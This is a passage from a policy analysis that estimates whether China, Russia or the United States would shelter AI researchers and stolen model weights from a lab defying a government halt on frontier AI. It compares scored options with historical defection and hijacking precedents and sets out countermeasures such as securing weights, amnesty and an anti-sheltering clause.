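Trading has the highest score in version A but not the highest probability, because it requires an American government willing to offer something in return. Snowden's case also suggests that Beijing might prefer to let awkward guests leave rather than trade them. Quiet absorption gets a 30% probability despite its negative score because the inputs might be wrong and because officials who wanted the technology could win the argument in Beijing.

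If the group reaches China and version A is four times as likely as version B, the chance that most of the group would still be sheltered after a year is about 40%. The chance that at least a few Chinese citizens from the group end up at Chinese companies is higher, perhaps 80%, since Beijing has no reason to turn its own people away.

### Common errors

Analysts often assume that Beijing thinks like Washington. Here, they would expect Chinese leaders to believe that the halt was ordered for safety, and to fear the lab's model as much as the Americans who stopped it do. An analyst can check for this assumption by swapping "Beijing" and "Washington" in each sentence of the analysis. If the argument still works, it probably contains nothing specific to China.

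Treating Beijing as simply opportunistic is the opposite mistake. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican also quoted in The Week, says Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". She may be right, but then Beijing has a reason not to end the halt by showing off American defectors.

Phrases such as "China wants" suggest that an analyst is treating the country as one actor. In version B, a technology official might see 39.6 points of progress from quiet absorption, while a trade negotiator sees an expected loss of 15 and a security officer sees a loss of 6. Each could be right about their own area and still recommend something different. A company might even hire several of the sixty before the leadership heard about them. An analyst would do better to identify which officials gain and lose from each option, and who would reach Xi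 first.

The result in version B depends so much on the lead that an old figure for the gap between American and Chinese models can change which option is best. Mint's *America versus China*, an opinion piece from September, cites a Mozilla report that puts the gap between the best closed American models and the best open ones, many of them Chinese, at 4.4 months. With that lead, version B saves China about 4.3 months and trading becomes the best option. With a lead of ten months, the top of the British institute's range for 2025, the gain is 9.3 months and shelter is clearly the best option. An estimate needs redoing if it doesn't date its gap figure or explain which models are compared.

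Older beliefs about China cause similar problems. Before its trip in late 2025, a delegation described in the Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing* suspected that many of Washington's assumptions about Chinese technology were out of date.

Ignoring quiet absorption may be the most serious error, because it makes the question look easy. In the table above, quiet absorption accounts for more than nine-tenths of the chance of shelter. An analyst who asks only whether China would announce that it was hosting an American lab will correctly answer "almost certainly not", and may then tell a minister that the risk is small. A sign of this mistake is a forecast that depends on a press release, a registered company or a new headquarters.

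### Signs to watch

Official statements deserve little weight, for the reasons Leicht gives. Further chip restrictions could make shelter more or less likely. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that America would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A complete cut-off would reduce Washington's leverage over China, but it would also give the newcomers fewer advanced chips to work with.

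A sign is useful when it would be much more likely if Beijing meant to shelter the lab than if it didn't. A sign that was twice as likely would raise the estimate for version A from 32% to about 48%.

These should raise the estimate:

- British or American government tests find that the gap between the best Chinese and American models has grown to ten months or more.
- Beijing lets its suspension of the minerals ban lapse on 27 January 2027, or cancels the AI dialogue, since it would then have less to lose.
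- Leading Chinese companies start giving senior research jobs to people from American labs who have no previous connection with China.
- After the group arrives, its members stop publishing and contacting old colleagues, and Chinese officials avoid questions about them.
- A Chinese model improves suddenly on tests with unpublished questions, soon after the group arrives.

These should lower it:

- The two governments put commitments on AI in writing. An agreed definition of an AI incident that included stolen weights would be especially significant.
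- Beijing limits the training of its own most advanced models.
- The Ministry of State Security publicises a spying case against a foreign AI researcher.
- Three months or more pass between the halt and the group's arrival.

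## The same steps applied to Russia and to the United States as host

Russia would probably be at least as willing as China to take in a defecting lab, but it could do much less with one. The United States, by contrast, has more chips than any other country but little to learn at present from a Chinese lab.

### What Russia could do with the lab

Russia has about 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 30.9 in China and 50.4 in the United States, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*. The Moscow region expects to add 66 megawatts this year instead of the planned 199. These totals include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, so they probably overstate what Russia could offer a lab.

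The war has made the shortage worse. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the internet company Yandex and one owned by Sberbank, the state-owned bank that leads Russia's AI effort. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) estimates that these sites account for roughly 11% of national capacity and says full repairs could take six months. One of them housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. They run on Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that Russia will struggle to replace, according to an expert quoted in The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*.

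Trend's *Putin nariadil návrat k písacím strojom* reports, second-hand, that Sberbank obtained only about 9,000 AI chips between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and early 2025, while Microsoft bought almost 500,000 in a single year. If all 9,000 were A100s running at 40% of peak speed, they would need almost three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which China's draft rules would control a model's export.

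Russia can't easily make up the difference. Its most advanced chipmaking effort aims at 65-nanometre production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Leading manufacturers reached that stage about twenty years ago. Sberbank hopes to run its GigaChat model on Chinese chips, but Reuters (2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are competing for the same Huawei chips.

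Russian models are correspondingly weak. Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* reports that in late 2025 the best of them ranked 25th on a Russian-language site where users compare models, behind old versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Russian AI companies had raised about $30 million in venture funding the year before. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, points out that the sector has survived sanctions that should have destroyed it. Russian companies' use of cloud AI chips also grew sixfold in the year to mid-2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). But that growth comes from businesses using AI in customer support and fraud prevention, so it is weak evidence that Russia could train a leading model.

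Running one would be much easier. A model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per weight, would fit in the memory of about 35 A100s, though in practice it would need somewhat more. Russia could therefore give a few research teams or intelligence units access to the stolen model in version B.

For Russia, the lab's useful lead is still about seven months, the gap between the lab's model and the best Chinese ones, because Russia can download Chinese models for free. Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026) says Russia increasingly relies on Chinese and Western models with published weights. The formula for capability gain would overstate the lead here, because it measures how long the host's own developers would take to catch up. For Russia that could be three years, which would make the weights worth more than 31 months.

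This estimate assumes that a tenth of this lead survives the move in version A, where the newcomers have few chips, and half survives in version B. With the same delays as in China, Russia gains 0.3 months in version A and 3 months in version B. Speeding up Russian research adds almost nothing, because the results would still be worse than the free Chinese models. If China stopped its developers from publishing their best work, the lab's weights would become more valuable to Russia.

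### Who has left Russia

The sixty would be moving to a country that many technical workers have left. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year, though 80% of them still worked for Russian companies (Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022)). Johannes Wachs independently found a similar share in *Digital traces of brain drain*, using the locations that active software developers listed online. By November 2022, 11.1% of developers who had been in Russia before the war listed a new country, compared with 2.8% in similar countries nearby. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) puts the upper estimate at one in four.

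The ministry, which has an obvious interest in saying so, later said that two-thirds of those who left in 2022 had returned, according to Interfax's *Two thirds of IT specialists who left Russia in 2022 returned*. Scientists were also leaving in growing numbers before the war. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that emigration among researchers and other highly qualified specialists rose from 14,000 in 2012 to almost 70,000 less than a decade later, according to The Moscow Times' *Exodus of Russian Researchers Grew Fivefold Since 2012*. None of these figures is specific to AI researchers.

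Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and courts for Russia's failure to compete. He notes that the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad, and warns that in Iran, members of the elite took over the technology companies that had grown up under sanctions. A lab that defected to Russia would have no better protection. Russian-born staff at American labs might also be the least willing to go, since some of them left Russia to escape the war.

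### Russia's record of sheltering people

Russia has shown with Edward Snowden that it will shelter a wanted foreigner for many years. The case of Jan Marsalek shows how it does so quietly. Marsalek, an Austrian, was chief operating officer of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after billions of euros turned out to be missing. Diehl, Dobrokhotov and colleagues (2025) report in *A Window Into the Moscow Life of Wirecard’s Jan Marsalek* that he took a private jet to Belarus, where Russian agents met him and brought him to Moscow. He has since used at least six identities, including those of two priests.

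When Germany asked for legal assistance in 2021, Russia replied that it did not know where he was and suggested asking Kazakhstan. A senior German official later tried to include him in a prisoner exchange, but the Kremlin ignored the attempt.

Moscow also put Marsalek to work. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How prosecutors brought a Russian spy ring operating in the UK* describes him as the link between Russian intelligence and six Bulgarians who spied in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. In *Did Jan Marsalek have contacts with the German secret service?*, Walder (2026) quotes messages in which Marsalek wrote that a high-security laptop was on its way to the headquarters of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

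Marsalek was not a stranger to Moscow, though. Babel's *The head of a German corporation Jan Marsalek planned to take control* says he met Stanislav Petlinsky, a Russian with a background in military intelligence, in July 2014. Diehl and colleagues say Petlinsky recruited him, which Petlinsky denies. If they are right, Russia rescued its own agent in 2020. Snowden's case is better evidence of how Moscow might treat sixty people it didn't know.

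The FSB would probably be at least as suspicious as its Chinese counterpart. Charter97 says the security services, especially the FSB, increasingly determine Russia's AI policy.

### How much more Russia has to lose

Sanctions already block most of what Washington could deny a Russian AI project. Russian companies buy advanced chips through middlemen in other countries, so the United States could sanction more of those middlemen, or the Chinese companies that supply Russia. Sanctioning the Chinese companies would hurt Russia more but would start a quarrel with Beijing. Moscow also has a little more to lose than it did a year ago, because in October President Trump agreed a deal with President Putin to import diesel.

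A military attack on China is almost unthinkable, but Ukraine is already attacking Russia. It would need no encouragement from Washington to strike a Russian data centre that held a leading American model. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that Putin has approved a plan to build data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, where old mines could protect them. But building underground would raise costs by 40%, according to Notizie.it.

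The Russian figures below combine these differences in the scoring model. They use the gains above, cut the loss from American retaliation from 60 points to 20, and raise the political gain from open hosting from 5 points to 10. China benefits from an American halt and would not want to provoke Congress into lifting it, whereas Russia is too far behind for the halt to help it much. All other inputs are the same as for China.

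| Option | Russia, version A | Russia, version B | China, version A | China, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hosting | −9 | 18 | −18 | 21 |
| Quiet absorption | −9.2 | 7 | −4.8 | 18.6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trading the people back | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In version B, Russia gains less than half as many months as China, but open hosting scores almost as well for Russia as for China because retaliation would hurt it little. If retaliation took 60 points off Russia's score, open hosting would score −10. In version A, trading is clearly best, and Russia has recent experience with it. In 2024 it got back Vadim Krasikov, who had committed a murder in Berlin, in an exchange that freed the American reporter Evan Gershkovich.

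If such a group reached Russia, the chance that most of its members would still be there a year later might be 40% in version A and 75% in version B, compared with 32% and 70% for China. These guesses give some weight to Russia's record as well as to the scores. However, far fewer people would choose to go to Russia than to China.

### Russia as a route to Beijing

Russia might be more important as a route for the weights to reach China. Moscow could give Beijing a copy and ask for Huawei chips in return. T2COM (2025), a US Army paper, already describes Russia as increasingly dependent on Beijing in AI. If the copy arrived a month after the weights reached Russia, China would still save about 4.5 months without taking in any defectors, and could deny any involvement with them.

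Both governments have reasons to hesitate. Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions* describes Russian unease about relying too much on Chinese technology, and Moscow would be giving up the one AI asset that China lacked. Chinese engineers would have to consider whether Russian intelligence had tampered with the model, which would lose value with every month they spent checking.

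People are less likely than weights to move on from Russia to China. Chinese citizens could go straight to China, and Russia would lose any American researcher it handed over, whereas it could share the weights and keep a copy. As a rough guess, weights that reached Russia would have an even chance of being in China within a year, but there is only about a 10% chance that most of the people would be. An analyst should therefore treat version B in Russia as half a Chinese case, whatever Beijing says about it.

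### Would Washington shelter a Chinese lab?

Suppose instead that Beijing orders a leading Chinese developer to stop its most advanced work, and sixty of its staff reach California. Beijing has shown no interest in a general halt, so the order would more likely be part of a state takeover of a powerful model. Americans would more readily welcome people fleeing a takeover than people fleeing a safety rule.

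The United States would gain little capability, because the Chinese lab would be behind. It could learn how Chinese developers get good results from few chips, but they already publish much of this, along with the weights of many of their models. If the lab sped up American research by 1% for two years, that would save about a week.

The result would be very different if the Chinese lab were seven months ahead. Its staff could start work on large clusters in the United States straight away and try experiments that a shortage of chips had ruled out at home. Former classmates at American companies could vouch for them. If they were productive after two months instead of four, and kept 70% of their lead instead of half, the United States would gain 3.7 months in version A, a month more than China gains in the original case.

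Propaganda would be simpler for Washington than for Beijing, at least under a president who opposes halting AI, but vetting would be just as hard. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Chinese officers could pressure relatives still in China. American export rules might also require a licence before the Chinese citizens among the sixty could see a lab's controlled technology, so admitting them to the country would be easier than letting them work in the lab.

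Beijing could retaliate by restricting minerals again or by stopping Americans from leaving China. With China's values for security and retaliation, quiet absorption of a lab that is behind scores −19.6. Beijing is used to losing researchers to America, so the chance of retaliation might be only 10%, but the score would still be −10.6. On these figures, Washington should turn the sixty away.

American history suggests that the United States would often shelter people fleeing a rival power. In 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, flew an advanced MiG-25 fighter to Japan. The United States gave him asylum, and its specialists helped take the aircraft apart before Japan returned it in crates. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the American embassy in Beijing sheltered the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi for about a year. Congress later let tens of thousands of Chinese students and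 other Chinese nationals stay permanently. A 1949 law also allows the government to admit up to 100 people a year, including families, for intelligence or national security reasons, regardless of the usual immigration rules.

One counterexample is Wang Lijun, a vice-mayor of Chongqing and its former police chief, who entered the American consulate in Chengdu in February 2012 with damaging information about his superior. He left about a day later with officials from Beijing, by his own choice according to the State Department. Xi Jinping, then vice-president, was due in Washington the following week. A president who wanted to protect a trade truce might find a similar way to avoid sheltering a lab.

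Still, most of the sixty would probably stay, and the score doesn't reflect this, for two reasons. It leaves out what defectors know about their own country's secrets, which can make them worth questioning even if their lab is behind. It is also calculated as if one decision-maker weighed all the drawbacks. In America, companies would decide whether to hire the newcomers, and courts might block their return, and neither would have to deal with China's response. There is perhaps a 75% chance that most would be working in the United States a year later, though almost certainly at several companies and not as a lab under its own name.

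The first omission also affects the Chinese case, because the sixty would know a good deal about American labs' security and their work for the Pentagon. If that knowledge were worth 5 to 10 points to Beijing, quiet absorption in version A would score between 0.2 and 5.2 instead of −4.8. It would beat refusal but not an immediate trade. Questioning the people first and trading them later would give Beijing the same information, so it would still be the better choice.

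### What is particular to China

Of the three hosts, only China both trails the defecting lab in AI and is well enough equipped to use what the lab brings. If Chinese developers overtook American ones, the United States would have the most to gain from a defecting lab. If Russia obtained Chinese chips in large numbers, it would be in a similar position to China, on a smaller scale.

China is also unusual in how many of its citizens work at American labs. They can go home without asking for shelter, which makes quiet absorption easier to arrange and harder to detect. Russia also has many technical workers abroad, but it has trouble attracting them back. The United States would have few citizens to bring home from Chinese labs. China has more to lose than Russia from worse relations with Washington, but it is also better able to hit back, so the likely damage from retaliation has to be estimated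 separately for each host.

Any rival would have to suspect the newcomers, and their knowledge would lose value over time to any rival still developing its own models. Whether a host could trade them back depends more on its political system. Beijing and Moscow can hand over a foreigner when it suits them, while an American president might have to persuade a judge. That makes a promise of protection more believable from Washington than from Beijing or Moscow.

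## What a halting government can do beforehand

Before ordering a halt, Washington could influence whether Beijing would shelter a lab that defied the order. It could agree with China on what happens to people who defect, or act alone to reduce what defectors could bring and how many people would want to go. Nobody has tried either approach with AI researchers, so the best evidence is a draft treaty that no government has adopted and a Cold War agreement about hijacked planes.

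### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

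Limits on computing alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Historically, the amount needed has fallen by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could match a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, and for that reason it also addresses researchers who move abroad.

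Article VIII of the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed agreement would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. The team wants researchers to know they risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement. An American halt order would need a similar clause to cover citizens working in China. The United States could hardly enforce it there, but it could prosecute sponsors and former colleagues who helped from inside the United States.

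Under Article IX, inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors inside selected organisations, partly to discourage secret plans to relocate. Article X offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. This could be a problem for a host that quietly absorbed the lab, because one unhappy member of the sixty could reveal the arrangement and get asylum elsewhere.

The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so a host would have to offer them more. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research. Paying 5,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion annually, which a government that had just closed its most valuable industry might consider cheap.

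Countries that stayed outside the coalition would lose access to its chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could refuse to import their AI services. Countries that joined could use the coalition's data centres for permitted work. If this didn't persuade a country to join, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and eventually take the protective actions in Article XII.

### Why the draft doesn't settle the Chinese case

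The plan needs China as a founding member. The pressure on outsiders would then fall on countries such as Russia. That pressure would be much weaker if China stayed out, since China makes some of its own chips and is a major trading partner of most potential members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

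The MIRI team concedes that even a few relocating researchers could matter, which counts against its claim that the agreement can work without every country. The team replies that a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage in computing. That answer is reasonable for North Korea but poor for China, which already trains models close to the frontier.

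Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but think a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely.

The MIRI team wants governments to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, protects everyone's right to leave any country, although governments may limit it for national security. A broad travel ban would look a lot like the restrictions that China reportedly puts on its own AI researchers. It might also make some people who had never considered leaving want to go.

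### How Cuba and the United States dealt with hijackers

In 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to stop sheltering each other's fugitives, despite their hostility. Hijackers had diverted planes from the United States to Cuba more than ninety times since 1968, according to OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog. Many hijackers sympathised with the Cuban revolution and expected a welcome. Cuba often gave Black radical activists asylum and paid their living expenses while they settled in or went to college.

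Others had a much worse time. The journalist Brendan Koerner describes how Cuba's secret police interrogated hijackers for weeks and accused them of working for the CIA. The lucky ones then went to a decrepit dormitory in Havana, where each American had sixteen square feet of living space. The police sent those they disliked to brutal sugar-harvesting camps. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, despised the hijackers but enjoyed embarrassing Washington, and the airlines paid him an average of $7,500 to get each plane back.

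Cuba proposed returning hijackers as early as 1961, when most of them were Cubans fleeing to Florida. The United States refused because it regarded them as refugees. It became willing to negotiate once Americans began hijacking planes to Cuba in large numbers, but it still expected to give asylum to most people who came the other way. Cuba did not reply to the first American draft of an agreement.

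A particularly violent case helped break the deadlock. In November 1972 three fugitives hijacked a Southern Airways plane, demanded $10 million and threatened to crash it into a nuclear site in Tennessee. They shot the co-pilot, who survived, and eventually landed in Havana, where police arrested them. They hadn't gone there out of sympathy with the revolution, and Castro had little use for them. He was also trying to repair relations with Latin American governments, whose airlines had suffered hijackings too. Cuba was holding talks about hijacking with Canada and Mexico, according to a White House memo published by the State Department.

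The United States and Cuba had no diplomatic relations, so they made a hijacking agreement by exchanging notes through Swiss and Czechoslovak diplomats on 15 February 1973. The *Memorandum of Understanding on Hijacking of Aircraft and Vessels and Other Offenses* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974) required each country to return hijackers or try them for the offence with the most severe penalty. If local law didn't punish the act, the country had to return them, except for minor offences. It also had to return the plane and any ransom.

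The exception for political fugitives was narrow. A country could show leniency only if the hijackers' government was pursuing them for strictly political reasons, and if they faced imminent death, had no other way to escape, and had not extorted money or injured anyone on board. The agreement applied only to future cases, so neither government had to give up anyone it had already taken in.

Hijackings to Cuba fell sharply after the 1973 hijacking agreement between the United States and Cuba, though American airports had also begun screening every passenger that January. Leich (1983), in *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*, notes that Cuba returned no hijackers while the agreement was in force. If the agreement helped, it was probably because potential hijackers no longer expected a refuge. The State Department's *Transmission of PRM NSC-17 Section on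 Cuba* (1977) describes it as a valuable "psychological deterrent".

### Why Cuba ended the agreement

Both governments had also promised to punish anyone who used their territory to organise attacks on the other. In April 1976 gunmen killed a Cuban fisherman in the Straits of Florida, and Cuban exiles in Miami claimed responsibility. Castro threatened to withdraw unless Washington punished such attacks, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Threat to U.S.-Cuba agreement*. That October a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner and killed all 73 people on board. Castro blamed the CIA and gave the required six months' notice to end the agreement. Washington denied involvement and called his decision "unjustified and arbitrary" in the State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*.

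Cuba kept cooperating in practice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Havana follows through in punishing skyjacking* (1980) reports that Cuba sent two hijackers back in September 1980 to face American piracy charges. In 1983, at the United States' request, it provided a list of hijackers' names and sentences going back to April 1980. Cuba evidently had its own reasons for not wanting hijackers.

The United States found it harder to punish people its public liked. *Memorandum From Attorney General Civiletti to President Carter* warned that juries in Florida would sympathise with Cubans who had hijacked boats to escape. Civiletti still recommended prosecuting the dangerous cases, because an honest attempt, even if it failed, would help keep Cuba's cooperation on hijacked planes.

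This precedent fits version A of the running case much better than version B. Cuba gave up little when it stopped sheltering hijackers, but China would lose months of AI progress by turning the lab away, especially if it refused the weights.

### What a clause against sheltering would need

The United States and China have no extradition treaty, but they could sign a short memorandum like the US memorandum with Cuba. Beijing would probably reject an agreement that protected only an American halt. It might be more interested in a reciprocal agreement, since it has already tried to stop Chinese AI companies and researchers from leaving. Both governments would find it easier to agree before a halt, when neither knows which way the next defectors will go.

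The definition would have to leave out ordinary job changes, because Beijing would not agree to turn away Chinese citizens coming home. It could cover members of a halted lab who continue its forbidden work together, and anyone who arrives with stolen weights. A host could still split the group among several companies and claim the lab no longer existed.

Each government could promise to notify the other through the new AI incident channel within 72 hours of learning of such an arrival. The memorandum would have to list these arrivals as incidents. A short deadline would give Washington time to act before the newcomers became useful. Beijing's failure to report the sixty would also be easier to prove than what they were working on.

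The Cuban rule of return or prosecution is harder to copy, because hijacking was a crime in both the United States and Cuba, but defying an American halt would not be a crime in China. China could deport the foreigners under its immigration law. It can't extradite its own citizens, so it might promise to keep them out of advanced AI research for two years. The rule would be easier to apply to the theft of weights, because the United States and China both punish the theft of trade secrets and China could try its own citizens for it.

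Washington would have similar trouble honouring the agreement. American law generally allows extradition only under a treaty, and a judge might block the deportation of a Chinese researcher who feared persecution. Juries might also sympathise with the researcher, as Civiletti expected them to with the Cubans. A clause limited to stolen weights would avoid many of these problems and would probably have the best chance of success.

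Verification would be weak in either case. American officials could ask to interview the people named in a notification and check where they worked, but nobody could prove that China had deleted every copy of the weights.

In the scoring model, the clause could increase both the chance of retaliation and the reward for handing people back. In version B, a broken promise might raise the chance of retaliation from 25% to about 45%, just enough to make trading score higher than quiet absorption. Washington could also get this result by agreeing in advance to raise the reward from 8 points to 19. In version A, trading already has the highest score, so the clause would mainly help by giving both governments a procedure to follow.

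### What Washington could do alone

Securing the weights before the order is probably the most valuable step, because Beijing has a strong reason to shelter a group only if it brings them. The labs could tighten access to the weights, and the Commerce Department could prepare a letter restricting their export. If these steps cut the share of arriving groups that had weights from one in five to one in twenty, the chance of shelter would fall only from 40% to 34%. But China's average gain per arriving group, counting those it turns away as zero, would fall by about a third, from 1.6 months to 1.1.

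Early talks with the lab would mostly affect how many people left. Officials could explain what would end the halt and offer paid placements from its first day, so that staff would not have to choose between unemployment and a job in China. But a warning would also give people time to prepare, so discussing the terms of a halt would be safer than discussing its date.

Warning staff about how China might treat them would probably help less. Koerner says graphic reports about the Cuban camps did little to stop hijackings, because each hijacker expected to be the exception. AI researchers would be better informed and have more to lose, but some might be just as optimistic.

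An amnesty could bring people back after they had left. The President can pardon federal crimes already committed, and Congress could write a grace period into the halt law. If half of the sixty went home before teaching their hosts anything, China's gain in version A would fall from 2.7 months to about 1.4. In version B it would fall only from 6.6 to 6, because China would keep the weights. The offer would also make Chinese security officers more suspicious of anyone who might be negotiating a pardon.

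However, an amnesty promised in advance makes leaving for China less risky. A deadline of 60 days after the order would limit this problem, as would excluding anyone who had taken weights. It would also help if the memorandum required China to let people return, since a pardon is of little use to someone who can't leave the country.

| Measure | Input it changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on helping the work abroad | Number of arrivals and their outside support | Small |
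| Asylum for whistleblowers | Chance of discovery, and so of retaliation | Moderate under quiet absorption |
| Early talks and paid placements | Number of arrivals and what they know | Moderate in version A |
| Securing the weights | Whether version A or version B occurs | Large |
| Amnesty | Knowledge transferred, later research speed-up and security cost | Large in version A if early, small in version B |
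| Clause against sheltering | Chance of retaliation and value of a trade | Moderate, if China signs |

Washington could begin by raising the theft of model weights with Beijing. This need not hint at a halt, because theft would be a problem even if American labs never stopped. Washington could use the Trump-Xi meeting in Miami in mid-December to propose adding stolen weights to the incident channel.
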